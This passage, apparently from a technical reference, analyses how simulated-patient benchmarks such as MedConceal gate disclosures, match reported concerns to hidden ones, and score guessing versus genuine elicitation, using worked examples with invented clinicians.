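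This trace simplifies the rule, which has two thresholds. The sensitivity table lists only one, without specifying which. If 0.20 is the higher threshold, the concern opens on Dr Amin's second turn, as shown. If it is the lower one, her evidence must stay above it for the required number of turns, so the concern may open later.

The printed formula for p also lacks a constant term. A turn that scores zero on all eleven inputs therefore gets σ(0) = 0.5, and with the values above, two such turns would open every concern the patient has. The software presumably includes a constant, but anyone rebuilding the simulator from the equations alone would get a patient that reveals its concerns too easily.

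Ten of the eleven inputs describe the clinician's turn in general, and only the word overlap depends on the particular concern. Suppose Mr Hale is also worried about paying for the bus to the clinic. Both worries are financial, so if Dr Amin's turns share no words with either description, the two get identical scores and reach the threshold at the same time. An optional setting tightens the thresholds as the patient reveals concerns, which should hold some back. Word overlap is also a crude measure of meaning. "Can you afford them?" would match a description that contains the word "afford", but "Is it hard to make ends meet?" might match nothing.

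In the intervention task, the clinician must also deal with the concern after it comes out. A second logistic model scores how well each turn does this, from the same ten signals. With q for that score, the simulator keeps another average:

A(t+1) = βA(t) + (1 − β)q(t)

The concern counts as addressed once q and A have each met their own threshold for a set number of consecutive turns. These turns must come after a minimum delay from the reveal, so one persuasive sentence is not enough. In the published results, the average gap between reveal and address is exactly 3.0 turns for several systems and never lower, which suggests that the rules impose a minimum of three.

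### What the record leaves out

The model that scores the turns receives the clinician's latest turn, a few of her earlier ones and any question the patient is waiting for her to answer, but not the patient's reply. No other step in the update checks the reply either, so the record changes because of what the clinician said. "Revealed" therefore means that the clinician has said enough to meet the rules for disclosure.

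The record of whether a concern has been revealed should usually match what the patient says, because the simulator is meant to let the patient talk about a concern once it is open. But the two can differ. After Dr Amin's second turn, the record marks the cost worry as revealed, even if the language model playing Mr Hale then writes that he is managing fine. The opposite error could be worse for a clinician. If the model mentions too early that money has been tight, the record still lists the worry as hidden, so a doctor who listened well and reported it looks like one who guessed.

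A 4C coder can record a circumstance that the patient volunteered. Han and colleagues' three states don't allow for this, because only the clinician's turns can change a concern from hidden to another state.

A concern likewise becomes "addressed" when the clinician's turns have scored well for long enough. The benchmark's main results do not separately report whether the patient accepted the plan. Han and colleagues had an annotator check a sample of both kinds of transition against the dialogues, but the simulator makes no such check during an interview.

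### Gates that open on the topic

Benchmarks of diagnostic questioning can use a simpler rule for revealing information, because a patient with a cough has little reason to hide it. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) describes EviMed, a benchmark of 1,000 cases that a language model has broken down into single facts. The simulated patient answers each question with the one or two most relevant facts, or says it is unsure if none are relevant. A separate component returns test results on request. The doctor's score for questioning is the share of the case's relevant facts obtained, so obtaining 6 of 15 scores 0.40.

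An evaluator can compute that share directly from the listed facts the simulator selects, without interpreting the conversation afterwards. The selection is harder to verify. A language model selects the facts relevant to each question, and if it misses one that the question plainly covered, a good question gets no credit.

The gate also doesn't reward tact, because it would release a shameful secret as readily as a sore throat. If Mr Hale's profile listed as facts that he skipped doses and couldn't afford the box, Dr Amin's first question about the tablets might well have released both. The gate suits tests of whether a clinician can extract information.

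*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated patient that withholds information more coarsely, by whole sections of the record. The patient begins by giving only basic information and the main complaint. The history of the illness, past conditions, physical examination and further tests are separate sections, and each stays locked until the doctor model makes a query that satisfies predefined rules. Logging which section opened and when is easy, but a section can hold many facts, so the log is weak evidence that the doctor model knew to ask about any one of them.

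A finer-grained method gives the simulated patient at most one item from its hidden profile for each question. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychiatric interviews with 345 patients, built from 115 clinical profiles that cover 23 disorders. Before the patient replies, the simulator identifies the single profile item the question is about, or returns "none". Each item already has a first-person wording that describes everyday experience without naming the symptom. The model that writes the reply receives no clinical content from the profile except the chosen item and its wording.

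This makes credit easy to assign. If the patient describes lying awake until four, the evaluator can identify the question that prompted the disclosure. The step most likely to fail is again the first, matching the question to an item. When the simulator returns "none", the patient expresses uncertainty or says he does not have the problem. If the simulator fails to recognise an indirect question about sleep, a patient with insomnia may therefore deny having it, and the doctor would reasonably believe him.

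Shin and colleagues supplement the simulator's log with a language-model judge, which reads each turn and extracts what the doctor asked about and what the patient disclosed. *MedConceal*'s record has no such check on the patient's answer. The check would be stronger if the judge and the patient were different models, but in each of Shin and colleagues' two settings the same model is used for both and could misread a phrase the same way in both roles.

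### Gates that open on trust

A topic gate cannot represent a patient who understands the question but doesn't want to answer it. Designers of simulated therapy clients often face this problem and have added a measure of trust. In *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026), each private item in a client's profile is tagged with the topics that make it relevant and the minimum trust needed to reveal it. Trust runs from 1.0 to 4.0 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, the simulator raises or lowers it by 0.25 for a slight change or 0.5 for a significant one. An item that requires 4.0 therefore takes at least three significant gains or six slight ones. At the starting level, an item that requires 2.5 or less is available as soon as its topic comes up.

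When a therapist reaches a sensitive item too early, the simulation puts that item on a blocked list, and the client becomes more likely to resist by going quiet, changing the subject or pushing back. Suppose Mr Hale would reveal his worry about cost only once trust reached 3.0. If Dr Amin asked about money straight away, he might change the subject to football, and she would learn that money was a difficult subject but not why.

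*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, still under development, in which the simulated patient can reveal a hidden fact only if that fact's own condition is met and trust has reached the required threshold. Considerate behaviour raises trust, dismissive behaviour lowers it, and neutral behaviour doesn't change it.

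Keeping the opening condition separate from the trust requirement helps an evaluator diagnose a failure. If the log shows that the doctor met the opening condition but trust was too low, she raised the right topic in the wrong manner. However, nobody can confirm the trust value from the transcript. A reader can see that Mr Hale mentioned a new box of tablets, but not that his trust stood at 3.0 rather than 2.75. In PatientAct, trust also depends on the client's character, and anxious clients lose it readily when they sense rejection. The same remark can therefore lead one patient to reveal a concern and another to withhold it, which is realistic but makes it harder to check whether the simulation applies its disclosure rules consistently.

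*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem for AI companions rather than doctors. It argues that earlier gates are specified too imprecisely for others to rebuild, and gives a full table of rules for its own. The gate has five levels, from an opening that is always available, through feeling heard and feeling safe, to deep trust. A language model sorts each of the companion's turns into one of eight classes, and a fixed rule for each class moves the level. An accurate reflection cannot take the simulated user straight to deep trust.

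Because the rules are fixed, anyone with the sequence of classes can recompute every level and get the same result. They can also spot rules that look strange. For example, a lecture drops the simulated user one level, from "felt safe" to "felt heard", but a merely bland turn drops him two, to the level that a relevant question would have earned. The lecture also makes him guarded about the topic. A model still judges which class each turn belongs to, so the table confines the uncertainty to that step without removing it.

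Liu and colleagues also treat an open gate as permission, so the user may still withhold an unlocked item, and some items are never disclosed. An evaluator therefore has to read what the user wrote to identify disclosures, because a log of open gates records only what the user was allowed to disclose.

### What the reply model is given

A gate can also fail because the model that writes the patient's replies has access to facts the gate has not released. Liu and colleagues give their simulator all of the user's private material, along with the conditions for releasing it, and train it to withhold the material until those conditions are met. A judge then has to check for anything it disclosed too early. Mohta and colleagues instead give the reply model only the hidden facts that the gate has released. They also remove the unreleased facts from the profile before another model updates the patient's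 memory of the appointment, so that those facts cannot reach the reply model through that memory.

*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* tests this approach with people. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) reports 80 conversations between 20 clinicians or trainees and simulated patients. The adaptive patient has three levels of openness. Each turn by the therapist earns 0, 1 or 2 points for each of interpretation (i), emotional reaction (e), reflection (r) and exploration (x), and adds to a running total, apart from a little random noise:

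D = 0.2 × the sum over turns of (0.15 + i + e + r + 3x)

The patient is guarded while the running total D is below 4.5, shares specific personal matters once D reaches 4.5, and shares the most sensitive ones once it reaches 10. A turn that scores one point for reflection and one for exploration adds 0.83 to D, so six such turns end the guarded stage. A turn that scores no points adds only 0.03, so it would take 150 of those to end the stage. Unlike the evidence in *MedConceal*, D does not fade over time, and it does not fall if a therapist starts well and then turns cold.

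At each level, the reply model's prompt contains only the topics allowed at that level. The researchers compared this adaptive patient with one whose prompt held all the sensitive material from the start. A language model rated how much each reply disclosed, and its rating matched the simulator's intended level on 65.1% of the adaptive patient's turns and 31.1% of the other patient's. This comparison overstates the benefit of limiting the prompt, because the second patient had no instruction to hold back. When the researchers added that instruction and replayed the therapists' recorded turns, the second patient still disclosed sensitive material on 42% of turns, compared with 15% for the adaptive patient.

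Keeping a fact out of the prompt makes one thing easy to verify: the reply model cannot have copied a secret that it never received. It may still invent one, or infer it. A model that knows Mr Hale has lost his job could have him complain about money before the gate opens, by the same reasoning that Dr Brook used. Nor does adding a fact to the prompt ensure that the patient mentions it. The adaptive patient's replies missed the intended level on about a third of turns, which is a reason to be wary of any record that logs the gate and ignores the reply. (The rater was the same model that wrote the replies, gpt-4o-mini, so some of the mismatches may be rating errors.)

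The strictest way to control what a simulated patient says is to write its lines in advance. In *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to write like a person talking to a chatbot produced several possible utterances for each feature of a case, such as a tender scalp. During the interview, a second model only chooses among them. According to the poster, reviewers can then judge the patient's lines separately from any dialogue, and the patient is less likely to make up symptoms mid-conversation.

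Every sentence in the pool belongs to a known feature, so an evaluator who knows which line the patient gave also knows what he disclosed. The evaluator then only has to check whether the second model chose a line that answers the question. But a line written beforehand cannot refer to what the doctor has just said, and a patient who replies to a kind remark with a stock sentence may discourage her from asking more.

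Chouayfati and colleagues also assume that the patient has come willingly for a diagnosis, so their cases do not test whether a doctor can win over a reluctant patient. A designer could, however, put a gate like *MedConceal*'s in front of such a pool. When Dr Amin's second turn unlocked the worry about cost, the simulator would reply with Mr Hale's line about the new box of tablets and record that line alongside the change of state.

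## How is a reported concern matched to a hidden one?

After an interview, an evaluator scores the clinician's list of findings against the *gold concerns*, the hidden concerns listed in the patient's profile. The wording seldom matches. Dr Amin might write "can't pay for tablets until month end" where the profile has "rations his medication for financial reasons". A language model, called the *matcher*, judges whether the two entries describe the same concern.

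### What the clinician submits

For *MedConceal*, Han and colleagues gave the human clinicians a form that unlocked after they had taken five turns. The clinicians could enter several findings, each under one of the four categories. Han and colleagues told them that each patient had more than one hidden concern, and asked them to probe broadly and submit every concern they identified. An AI system reports its findings in the same format, in response to a separate prompt after the dialogue.

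The score depends partly on who writes the list of findings, even when the interview is the same. When Han and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write findings from the human clinicians' dialogues, precision fell from 0.72 to 0.50 and recall rose from 0.41 to 0.65. The clinicians seem to have reported only what they were fairly sure of.

### One finding, one concern

Suppose Mr Hale's profile lists three gold concerns: he can't pay for his tablets until the end of the month, he fears having a stroke as his father did, and he believes he needs the tablets only on days when he has a headache. The table shows two poor reports on him, scored with and without a limit on how many times a finding or a gold concern can count.

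| Report | No limit | Each counts once |
|---|---|---|
| One finding: "worried about his health and treatment" | Matches all three concerns: precision 1/1, recall 3/3 | Precision 1/1, recall 1/3 |
| Three findings: "can't afford his tablets", "short of money for prescriptions", "finds his medication expensive" | Three successes: precision 3/3 | Precision 1/3, recall 1/3 |

Without a limit on the number of matches, the vague report gets a perfect score. The repetitive one gets perfect precision, and a careless scorer who divides its three successes by the three gold concerns would give it perfect recall too. *One-to-one matching* prevents both errors by allowing each finding and each gold concern in at most one match. Han and colleagues use this rule. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) also uses it to score facts that models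 extract from research papers, with the stated aim of avoiding double-counting.

The rule limits how much credit a vague finding can get, but "worried about his health and treatment" still has a precision of 1 in the table. *MedConceal*'s matcher should reject that finding because it accepts a match only if the finding correctly identifies the specific concern.

Matching each entry to only one concern also penalises honest clinicians. If Dr Amin writes "can't afford his tablets and is frightened of a stroke" as a single entry, she has found two concerns but can get credit for only one. Clinicians who write in short, separate lines will score higher than those who write in full sentences.

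### Choosing the pairs

The rule doesn't determine which finding goes with which concern. Suppose instead that Mr Hale has two gold concerns, the price of his tablets and the bus fare to the clinic. Dr Amin first reports "struggles to pay for his care", then "can't afford his tablets". The matcher would accept the first finding for either concern, but the second only for the tablets.

A *greedy* procedure matches each finding, in order, to the first unmatched concern that fits. It pairs "struggles to pay for his care" with the tablets, which leaves no fitting concern for the second finding. With only one match, precision and recall are both 0.5. The best assignment pairs the first finding with the bus fare and the second with the tablets, so both scores are 1.0. Dr Amin would also have scored 1.0 under the greedy procedure if she had entered her two findings in the opposite order. Greedy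 pairing never finds more matches than the best assignment, and at worst it finds half as many.

Han and colleagues state the one-to-one rule but not which model does the matching or how it chooses the pairs. Other benchmarks are more explicit. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests questions whose answers are lists, an algorithm first pairs the given answers with the reference answers to maximize the total word overlap, and a language model then marks each pair correct or incorrect. Anyone can repeat the first step exactly. But an answer that shares words with the wrong reference answer may be paired with it, and the language model then never checks the right pair.

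*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the entire matching step. The model reads a list of predicted diagnoses and a list of recorded ones, pairs them one to one, and returns the number of pairs. This avoids the problem with shared words but doesn't guarantee the best assignment.

For *MedConceal*, the choice probably matters little in most cases. The order makes a difference only when two gold concerns are similar and a finding is vague enough to fit both. A matcher that requires the specific concern should seldom accept such a finding.

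### Fine-grained and coarse scores

After the matcher pairs findings with gold concerns, the scores depend on the number of findings (f), gold concerns (g) and matches (m). Precision is m ÷ f, recall is m ÷ g, and F1 is 2m ÷ (f + g).

These are the *fine-grained* scores, and the category label doesn't affect them. If Dr Amin mistakenly files the cost worry under "communication barriers", her match still counts, and the matcher records the labeling error separately.

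The *coarse* scores ignore the descriptions. Han and colleagues reduce both lists to the four categories and compare the counts. They don't print a formula, but the natural one takes, for each category, the smaller of the number of findings and the number of gold concerns, and adds these up:

c = min(f₁, g₁) + min(f₂, g₂) + min(f₃, g₃) + min(f₄, g₄)

Coarse precision is then c ÷ f and coarse recall is c ÷ g. The published results are consistent with these denominators. For every system, the ratio of the coarse score to the fine score is the same for precision and recall, as happens when both precision scores have the denominator f and both recall scores have the denominator g.

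Mr Hale's first profile has one money worry, one fear and one misconception. Dr Brook reports that he is worried about losing his health insurance (financial) and anxious about needing surgery (fear). Both descriptions are wrong, so her fine-grained scores are all zero. Her coarse precision is 2/2, her coarse recall is 2/3 and her coarse F1 is 0.8.

The coarse version also doesn't require the dialogue to support a finding. It compares two sets of labels, so a label that Dr Brook guessed from the chart counts as much as one she heard about. She could skip the interview, submit one finding in each of the four categories, and get a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/3 and an F1 of 0.86 for this patient.

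A clinician who understood the type of problem can therefore get a high coarse score, but so can one who understood nothing. In longer interviews, the small model Qwen-3.5-9B had a coarse precision of 0.452 and a fine-grained precision of 0.102, so more than three-quarters of its correct labels came without a correct description.

### Pooling the cases or averaging them

There are two ways to combine results from a benchmark's hundreds of patients. *Pooling* adds up the matches, findings and gold concerns from all cases, then calculates each score once from the totals. *Per-case averaging* calculates each score for every case, then takes the mean. Two invented cases are enough to show that the methods can give different scores.

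| | Findings | Gold concerns | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Per-case average | | | | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Pooled precision weights every finding equally, so the eight findings in case 2 dominate, while the average weights every patient equally. An averaged F1 may also differ from the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall, which would be 0.68 here.

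*MedConceal* pools the 300 cases for its main results and averages over them for its significance tests. The human clinicians' fine-grained precision is 0.721 pooled and 0.788 averaged per case, and their coarse precision is 0.791 pooled and 0.854 averaged. Han and colleagues tell readers to expect the two figures to differ. Pooled precision falls below the per-case average when longer lists are less accurate, so the clinicians tended to be less accurate when they reported more concerns for a patient.

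The ranking can also change depending on whether precision is pooled across cases or averaged per case. In eight-turn interviews, Qwen-3.5-9B has the highest pooled fine-grained precision of the AI systems, at 0.740, slightly ahead of the human clinicians. When precision is averaged per case, GPT-5.2 is the best AI system, at 0.623, but the humans are far ahead of it.

Qwen reported few findings, which could explain its fall. Its pooled recall was 0.111, and dividing recall by precision gives the number of findings per gold concern, here 0.15. That is about one finding for every seven hidden concerns, so Qwen probably submitted nothing for many patients. An empty list doesn't affect pooled precision, because it adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, but a per-case average has to give it some value. If that value is zero, a fall like Qwen's is expected. Reporting both figures, as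 Li and colleagues do, makes such cases easier to spot.

### Asking for the patient's own words

Dr Brook's line about cost is correct, so it would pass a test that only compared its meaning with the hidden concern. Han and colleagues added a second test to prevent fine-grained credit in cases like hers. The matcher must also find explicit evidence that the patient stated in the conversation, and it is instructed not to accept a match based only on the chart, a likely diagnosis or a plausible inference. If the matcher follows these instructions, Dr Amin keeps her score of 1.0 and Dr Brook gets zero.

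Matching a reported concern to a hidden one is harder than judging whether two phrases mean the same, because the matcher is given the hidden concern and then looks for evidence of it. Mr Hale's remark that it has been a difficult spring could refer to almost anything, but it can look like a disclosure to a reader who already knows he is short of money. The published description also doesn't specify whether a bare "yes" is enough when the clinician has put the concern into words for the patient.

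In 54% of GPT-5.2's eight-turn interviews, the matcher accepted at least one finding even though the reveal record showed that no gold concern had been revealed. This would never happen if both the matcher and the record were accurate, because a patient who disclosed nothing has given no evidence to cite. So the matcher credits guesses it was instructed to refuse, the record misses disclosures, or both. The record can certainly miss them, because it ignores the patient's reply.

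### How well do such judges agree with clinicians?

Counting shared words works badly on clinical text, though it would cost less than using a language model. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a physician score 400 lists of diagnoses for emergency patients with chest pain, then compared several automatic measures with those scores. One list contained 75% of the words in the reference because it repeated the patient's other conditions, but it missed a blood clot in the lung and the physician gave it the lowest mark. Word counts can also miss correct answers written as abbreviations, which share no words with the terms they stand for. A word count would likewise fail to match "can't make ends meet" with "financial barrier to treatment".

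The best word-based measure correlated with the physician's scores at 0.53, and a language-model judge at 0.74. Other researchers have tested judges on similar questions. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, asked physicians whether a proposed diagnosis was close enough to the true one that treatment would stay largely the same. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, compared a judge with physicians on whether the right diagnosis appeared in a list. *ASCENT* (2026) compared two language models with each other.

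| | What the judge decided | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | Correct diagnosis or not | Physicians, 112 diagnoses | Kappa 0.87 for answers by people, 0.70 for answers by AI |
| Buckley and colleagues | Right diagnosis in the list or not | Physicians, 1,467 lists | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues | Score from 1 to 5 | One physician, 400 lists | Correlation 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | Number of matching pairs | Manual review, 100 cases | Same number in 94% |
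| *ASCENT* | Match, too specific, too broad or other | Second language model, 313 diagnoses | 84%, kappa 0.62 |

These figures are respectable and in line with *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review in which agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 over 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Some of them make the judge look better than it is, though. Wu and colleagues adjusted their scoring rubric in light of a physician's ratings, so the good fit is partly a result of that adjustment. Li and colleagues started from fewer than two recorded diagnoses per patient on average, so the number of pairs could not differ much, and two readers can count the same number of pairs but choose different ones.

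High agreement can also come from easy cases. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) used judges to decide whether an answer about a medical image meant the same as the reference answer. On 500 examples, the main judge agreed with two others 94.8% and 92.2% of the time. But most of that agreement was on plainly wrong answers. All three judges rejected 410 answers, accepted 35, and split on 55, so they disagreed on more than half of the 90 answers that at least one of them accepted. A matcher for hidden concerns will also be given many obvious mismatches, such as a fear of stroke paired with a worry about bus fare, and its agreement with other judges on those shows little about how it handles close cases.

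Close cases mostly depend on how specific a statement has to be. In *ASCENT*, the first judge called 51 diagnoses too specific, and the second accepted 21 of those as correct. The second also accepted 7 of the 24 that the first called too broad. Changing the judge raised the overall F1 by 0.08 on the same answers. This problem is worse for hidden concerns than for diagnoses because hidden concerns have no standard vocabulary. Two sensible doctors could disagree about whether "worried about money" is the same concern as "can't pay for a new box until the end of the month".

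Judges that compare diagnoses tend to be too strict. In Nori and colleagues' study, the judge and the physicians disagreed five times, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge had rejected a correct answer. An earlier version of Wu and colleagues' judge gave scores that averaged 0.32 points below the physician's, and the revised version's averaged 0.03 below.

Judges showed the opposite bias in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), where they assessed whether a model had responded appropriately when it lacked some of the facts. By clinicians' standards, all four judges were too lenient more often than too strict, and one made 16 lenient errors and 1 strict error on 50 items. That task seems closer to the matcher's second test, whether the conversation supports a finding, than to its first. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text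 evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites a more encouraging result for checking single statements, in which a judge agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while no two clinicians agreed more than 88.5% of the time.

A lenient judge distorts comparisons between clinicians more than a strict one does, because leniency rewards long speculative lists. If a judge wrongly accepts one bad finding in ten, a clinician with one bad finding gains a tenth of a match on average, while a clinician with ten gains a whole match, provided that enough gold concerns are still unmatched. By contrast, a judge that wrongly rejects one true match in ten lowers every clinician's precision and recall by a tenth.

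The judge may also treat human and AI writing differently, which matters when a benchmark compares the two. Nori and colleagues' kappa was lower for AI answers than for human ones, though with 56 of each the difference could be chance. Pakull and colleagues had six models judge pairs of German discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, in both orders. For all six judges, when swapping the order changed the choice, the change favoured the model's summary more often than the person's. Those judges were rating quality rather than meaning, so the bias may not carry over to a matcher, but *MedConceal*'s matcher does read clinicians' hurried notes alongside AI systems' tidy extractions.

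Han and colleagues have not published a test of their matcher. Their blind audit of the reveal record covers 160 judgements of whether a turn revealed or addressed a concern, and the timing of those events in 24 complete dialogues. The annotator did not compare any findings with gold concerns. Han and colleagues also kept the matcher fixed when they replaced the model that scores the clinician's turns, so the published results don't show how much a different matcher would change the scores. In eight-turn interviews, the human clinicians and three of the five AI systems have fine-grained F1 scores within 0.04 of one another, which is half the shift that a change of judge produced in *ASCENT*.

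A small check can be useful. For *SciPaths* (2026), a benchmark that matches predicted scientific contributions to real ones, two people labelled 60 pairs, and this was enough to show that one candidate judge was much more permissive than the other. For *MedConceal*, two clinicians could label a similar sample of findings by people and by AI systems. For each finding, they would need to judge separately whether it names the same concern as the profile and which of the patient's sentences expresses it.

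## How can a score separate elicitation from guessing?

An evaluator who has both the matcher's results and the reveal record can sort every gold concern into one of four groups.

| | Clinician reported it | Clinician did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient revealed it | Grounded (Dr Amin's line about cost) | Dropped |
| Patient did not reveal it | Guessed (Dr Brook's line about cost) | Missed |

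Schwartz and colleagues sorted items in doctors' notes in much the same way, and their "fictitious" entries correspond to the guessed group here.

A clinician *guesses* when she reports a concern that the patient never revealed, and *drops* a concern when she leaves out one that the patient did reveal, perhaps because she missed it or thought it unimportant. If a score uses only the report, these two errors can cancel out. Suppose a patient has four concerns and reveals two. A clinician who reports exactly those two has a recall of 1/2, and so does a clinician who drops one of them and guesses one of the two unrevealed concerns.

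A missed concern is a failure of the interview because the clinician neither elicited nor recorded it. The table has no group for findings that match no gold concern. These findings are wrong and lower precision.

### Measures from the four groups

Han and colleagues define several measures for *MedConceal*, each a ratio of counts from these groups.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Reveal rate | (grounded + dropped) ÷ all gold concerns |
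| Ordinary precision | (grounded + guessed) ÷ all findings |
| Ordinary recall | (grounded + guessed) ÷ all gold concerns |
| Process-grounded precision | grounded ÷ all findings |
| Process-grounded recall | grounded ÷ (grounded + dropped) |
| Matched-but-no-reveal rate (MBNR) | cases with at least one guessed concern and no grounded or dropped ones ÷ all cases |

The reveal rate depends only on the dialogue, so a clinician's rate would stay the same even if she submitted a blank report. The process-grounded measures and MBNR use both the dialogue and the report, but MBNR gives each case a single yes or no.

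If the matcher rejected every guess, as its instructions require, the guessed group would be empty, and ordinary and process-grounded precision would be equal. In practice, its decisions often conflict with the reveal record. The two invented cases below assume that the record is right.

In case 1, Mr Hale has four gold concerns: the cost of his tablets, his mistaken belief about when he needs them, his fear of a stroke and the bus fare to the clinic. Dr Amin gets him to talk about the cost of the tablets and his fear of a stroke. She then reports that he can't afford his tablets or the bus and that he is worried about side effects. The cost of the tablets is therefore grounded, the fear of a stroke is dropped, the bus fare is guessed and the mistaken belief is missed. Her claim about side effects is wrong.

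In case 2, he has the same concerns except the bus fare, but reveals none of them to Dr Brook. She correctly reports that he is worried about the cost of his medication, but wrongly adds that he is anxious about needing surgery.

| | Case 1 (Dr Amin) | Case 2 (Dr Brook) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold concerns | 4 | 3 |
| Revealed | 2 | 0 |
| Findings | 3 | 2 |
| Reveal rate | 2/4 | 0/3 |
| Ordinary precision | 2/3 | 1/2 |
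| Ordinary recall | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| Process-grounded precision | 1/3 | 0/2 |
| Process-grounded recall | 1/2 | 0/0, undefined |
| MBNR flag | Off | On |

Dr Amin's precision falls from 2/3 to 1/3 because the bus fare no longer counts. Her recall is 1/2 on both versions, but only by coincidence. Ordinary recall counts two of Mr Hale's four concerns, including one she guessed. Process-grounded recall counts one of the two he revealed, because she left out the stroke.

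Dr Brook's process-grounded recall is undefined because Mr Hale gave her nothing to report. The average over the two cases is 1/2 if an evaluator leaves her case out and 1/4 if the evaluator counts it as zero. Pooling the concerns also gives 1/2, since her case adds nothing to the numerator or denominator. Leaving such cases out favors poor interviewers. A clinician who interviewed 300 patients, drew out a single concern and reported it would have a process-grounded recall of 1.

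The measure should therefore be reported with the reveal rate. Multiplying the two gives the share of all gold concerns that the patient revealed and the clinician reported. This share is 1/4 for Dr Amin. It still has a value when the patient reveals nothing, as with Dr Brook, because it can be counted directly, which gives 0/3.

The score can also depend on whether the scorer excludes unrevealed concerns before or after matching. Suppose Dr Amin's only line about money had been "struggles to pay for his care", which fits both the tablets and the bus fare. A matcher that considers all four gold concerns might pair it with the bus fare, which Mr Hale did not reveal, and she would lose the credit. Han and colleagues restrict the eligible concerns to those revealed. If they do this before matching, the line can only match the tablets.

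Han and colleagues' results tables include the reveal rate, the ordinary scores and MBNR, but neither of the process-grounded measures. The tables still give a minimum for guessing, because a clinician cannot have grounded more concerns than the patient revealed. In eight-turn interviews, GPT-5.2 had an ordinary fine-grained recall of 0.411 and a reveal rate of 0.247. If both figures pool the same concerns, at least 0.164 of all gold concerns were in its guessed group, or 40% of the concerns it got credit for. The share is higher if GPT-5.2 dropped any concerns that patients revealed.

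### What MBNR misses

MBNR is the only published *MedConceal* result aimed directly at guessing. It undercounts guesses because a single disclosure keeps its flag off for the whole interview, however many concerns the clinician then guesses. Dr Amin guessed the bus fare, but her flag stayed off because Mr Hale had revealed two other concerns.

Han and colleagues treat a low MBNR as good, but MBNR is also low for a system that reports little. A system that never reported anything would get the best possible score, since an empty list cannot match anything. Qwen-3.5-9B submitted so few findings in eight-turn interviews that it had few chances to trigger the flag, whatever those findings were based on.

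MBNR also cannot exceed the share of cases in which the patient revealed nothing. In longer interviews, patients revealed 94% of their concerns to Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, which left few cases that could be flagged. A low MBNR for that system is therefore weak evidence that it would refrain from guessing when a patient revealed nothing.

A longer list of findings is also more likely to raise the flag by luck, because one match is enough. If each finding independently has a one in five chance of matching by luck, a clinician who submits one finding raises the flag in 20% of the cases with no reveal, and one who submits four raises it in 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

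Two changes would deal with most of these problems. Neither comes from Han and colleagues; both are this reference's own analysis.

- The *conditional rate* divides the flagged cases by the cases with no reveal, instead of by all cases. It measures how often a clinician who has drawn out nothing still reports a correct concern.
- The *guessed share* counts concerns instead of cases. It is guessed ÷ (grounded + guessed), the share of the clinician's matched concerns that the patient had not revealed. It also equals 1 minus process-grounded precision divided by ordinary precision.

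The guessed share is 1/2 in case 1, although the flag is off, and 1 in case 2. The next table applies all three rates to three invented systems that each interview 100 patients with three concerns per patient.

| | Talkative system | Cautious system | Near-silent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with no reveal | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Of those, cases with a match | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Grounded concerns, all cases | 150 | 68 | 0 |
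| Guessed concerns, all cases | 100 | 12 | 3 |
| MBNR | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Conditional rate | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Guessed share | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

By MBNR, the talkative system looks slightly better than the cautious one, but the conditional rate shows that it guesses correctly every time a patient reveals nothing. The near-silent system still looks best by the conditional rate, although every concern it got right was a guess. The guessed share shows this, but it is based on only three matches, so an evaluator should publish the counts as well.

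The conditional rate can also change how bad a published figure looks. If GPT-5.2's reveal rate of 0.247 is an average over patients, at most 75.3% of its eight-turn interviews had no reveal. Its MBNR of 0.54 therefore implies a conditional rate of at least 0.54 ÷ 0.753, or 0.72. The same calculation gives at least 0.51 for the human clinicians, whose MBNR was 0.227. On these figures, the clinicians also often named a correct concern when the record showed no reveal. Calculating the exact rates would require the number of interviews with no reveal.

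### Finding the evidence and using it

Researchers who test AI systems on diagnosis have a similar problem, because a model can name the right disease after asking almost nothing. They can't simply copy the four groups, though, because patients usually can't disclose a diagnosis the way they can disclose a worry about money. The doctor has to infer the diagnosis from symptoms and test results, so inference is legitimate and the scorer has to decide how much evidence is enough.

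*EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses separate scores for finding evidence and using it. The models it tests query a patient's record through software tools instead of interviewing anyone, and then give a diagnosis. For each case, GPT-5.2 extracted the passages needed to support the right diagnosis and distinguish it from competing diagnoses, and physicians reviewed some of its choices. *Acquisition* measures how much of this evidence the model retrieved, and *Cognition* measures how much of it the model used in its final reasoning. The table shows results for 100 cases from the JAMA Network's journals, in which the models had to name the disease without a list of options.

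| Model | Acquisition | Cognition | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 70.9% | 50% |
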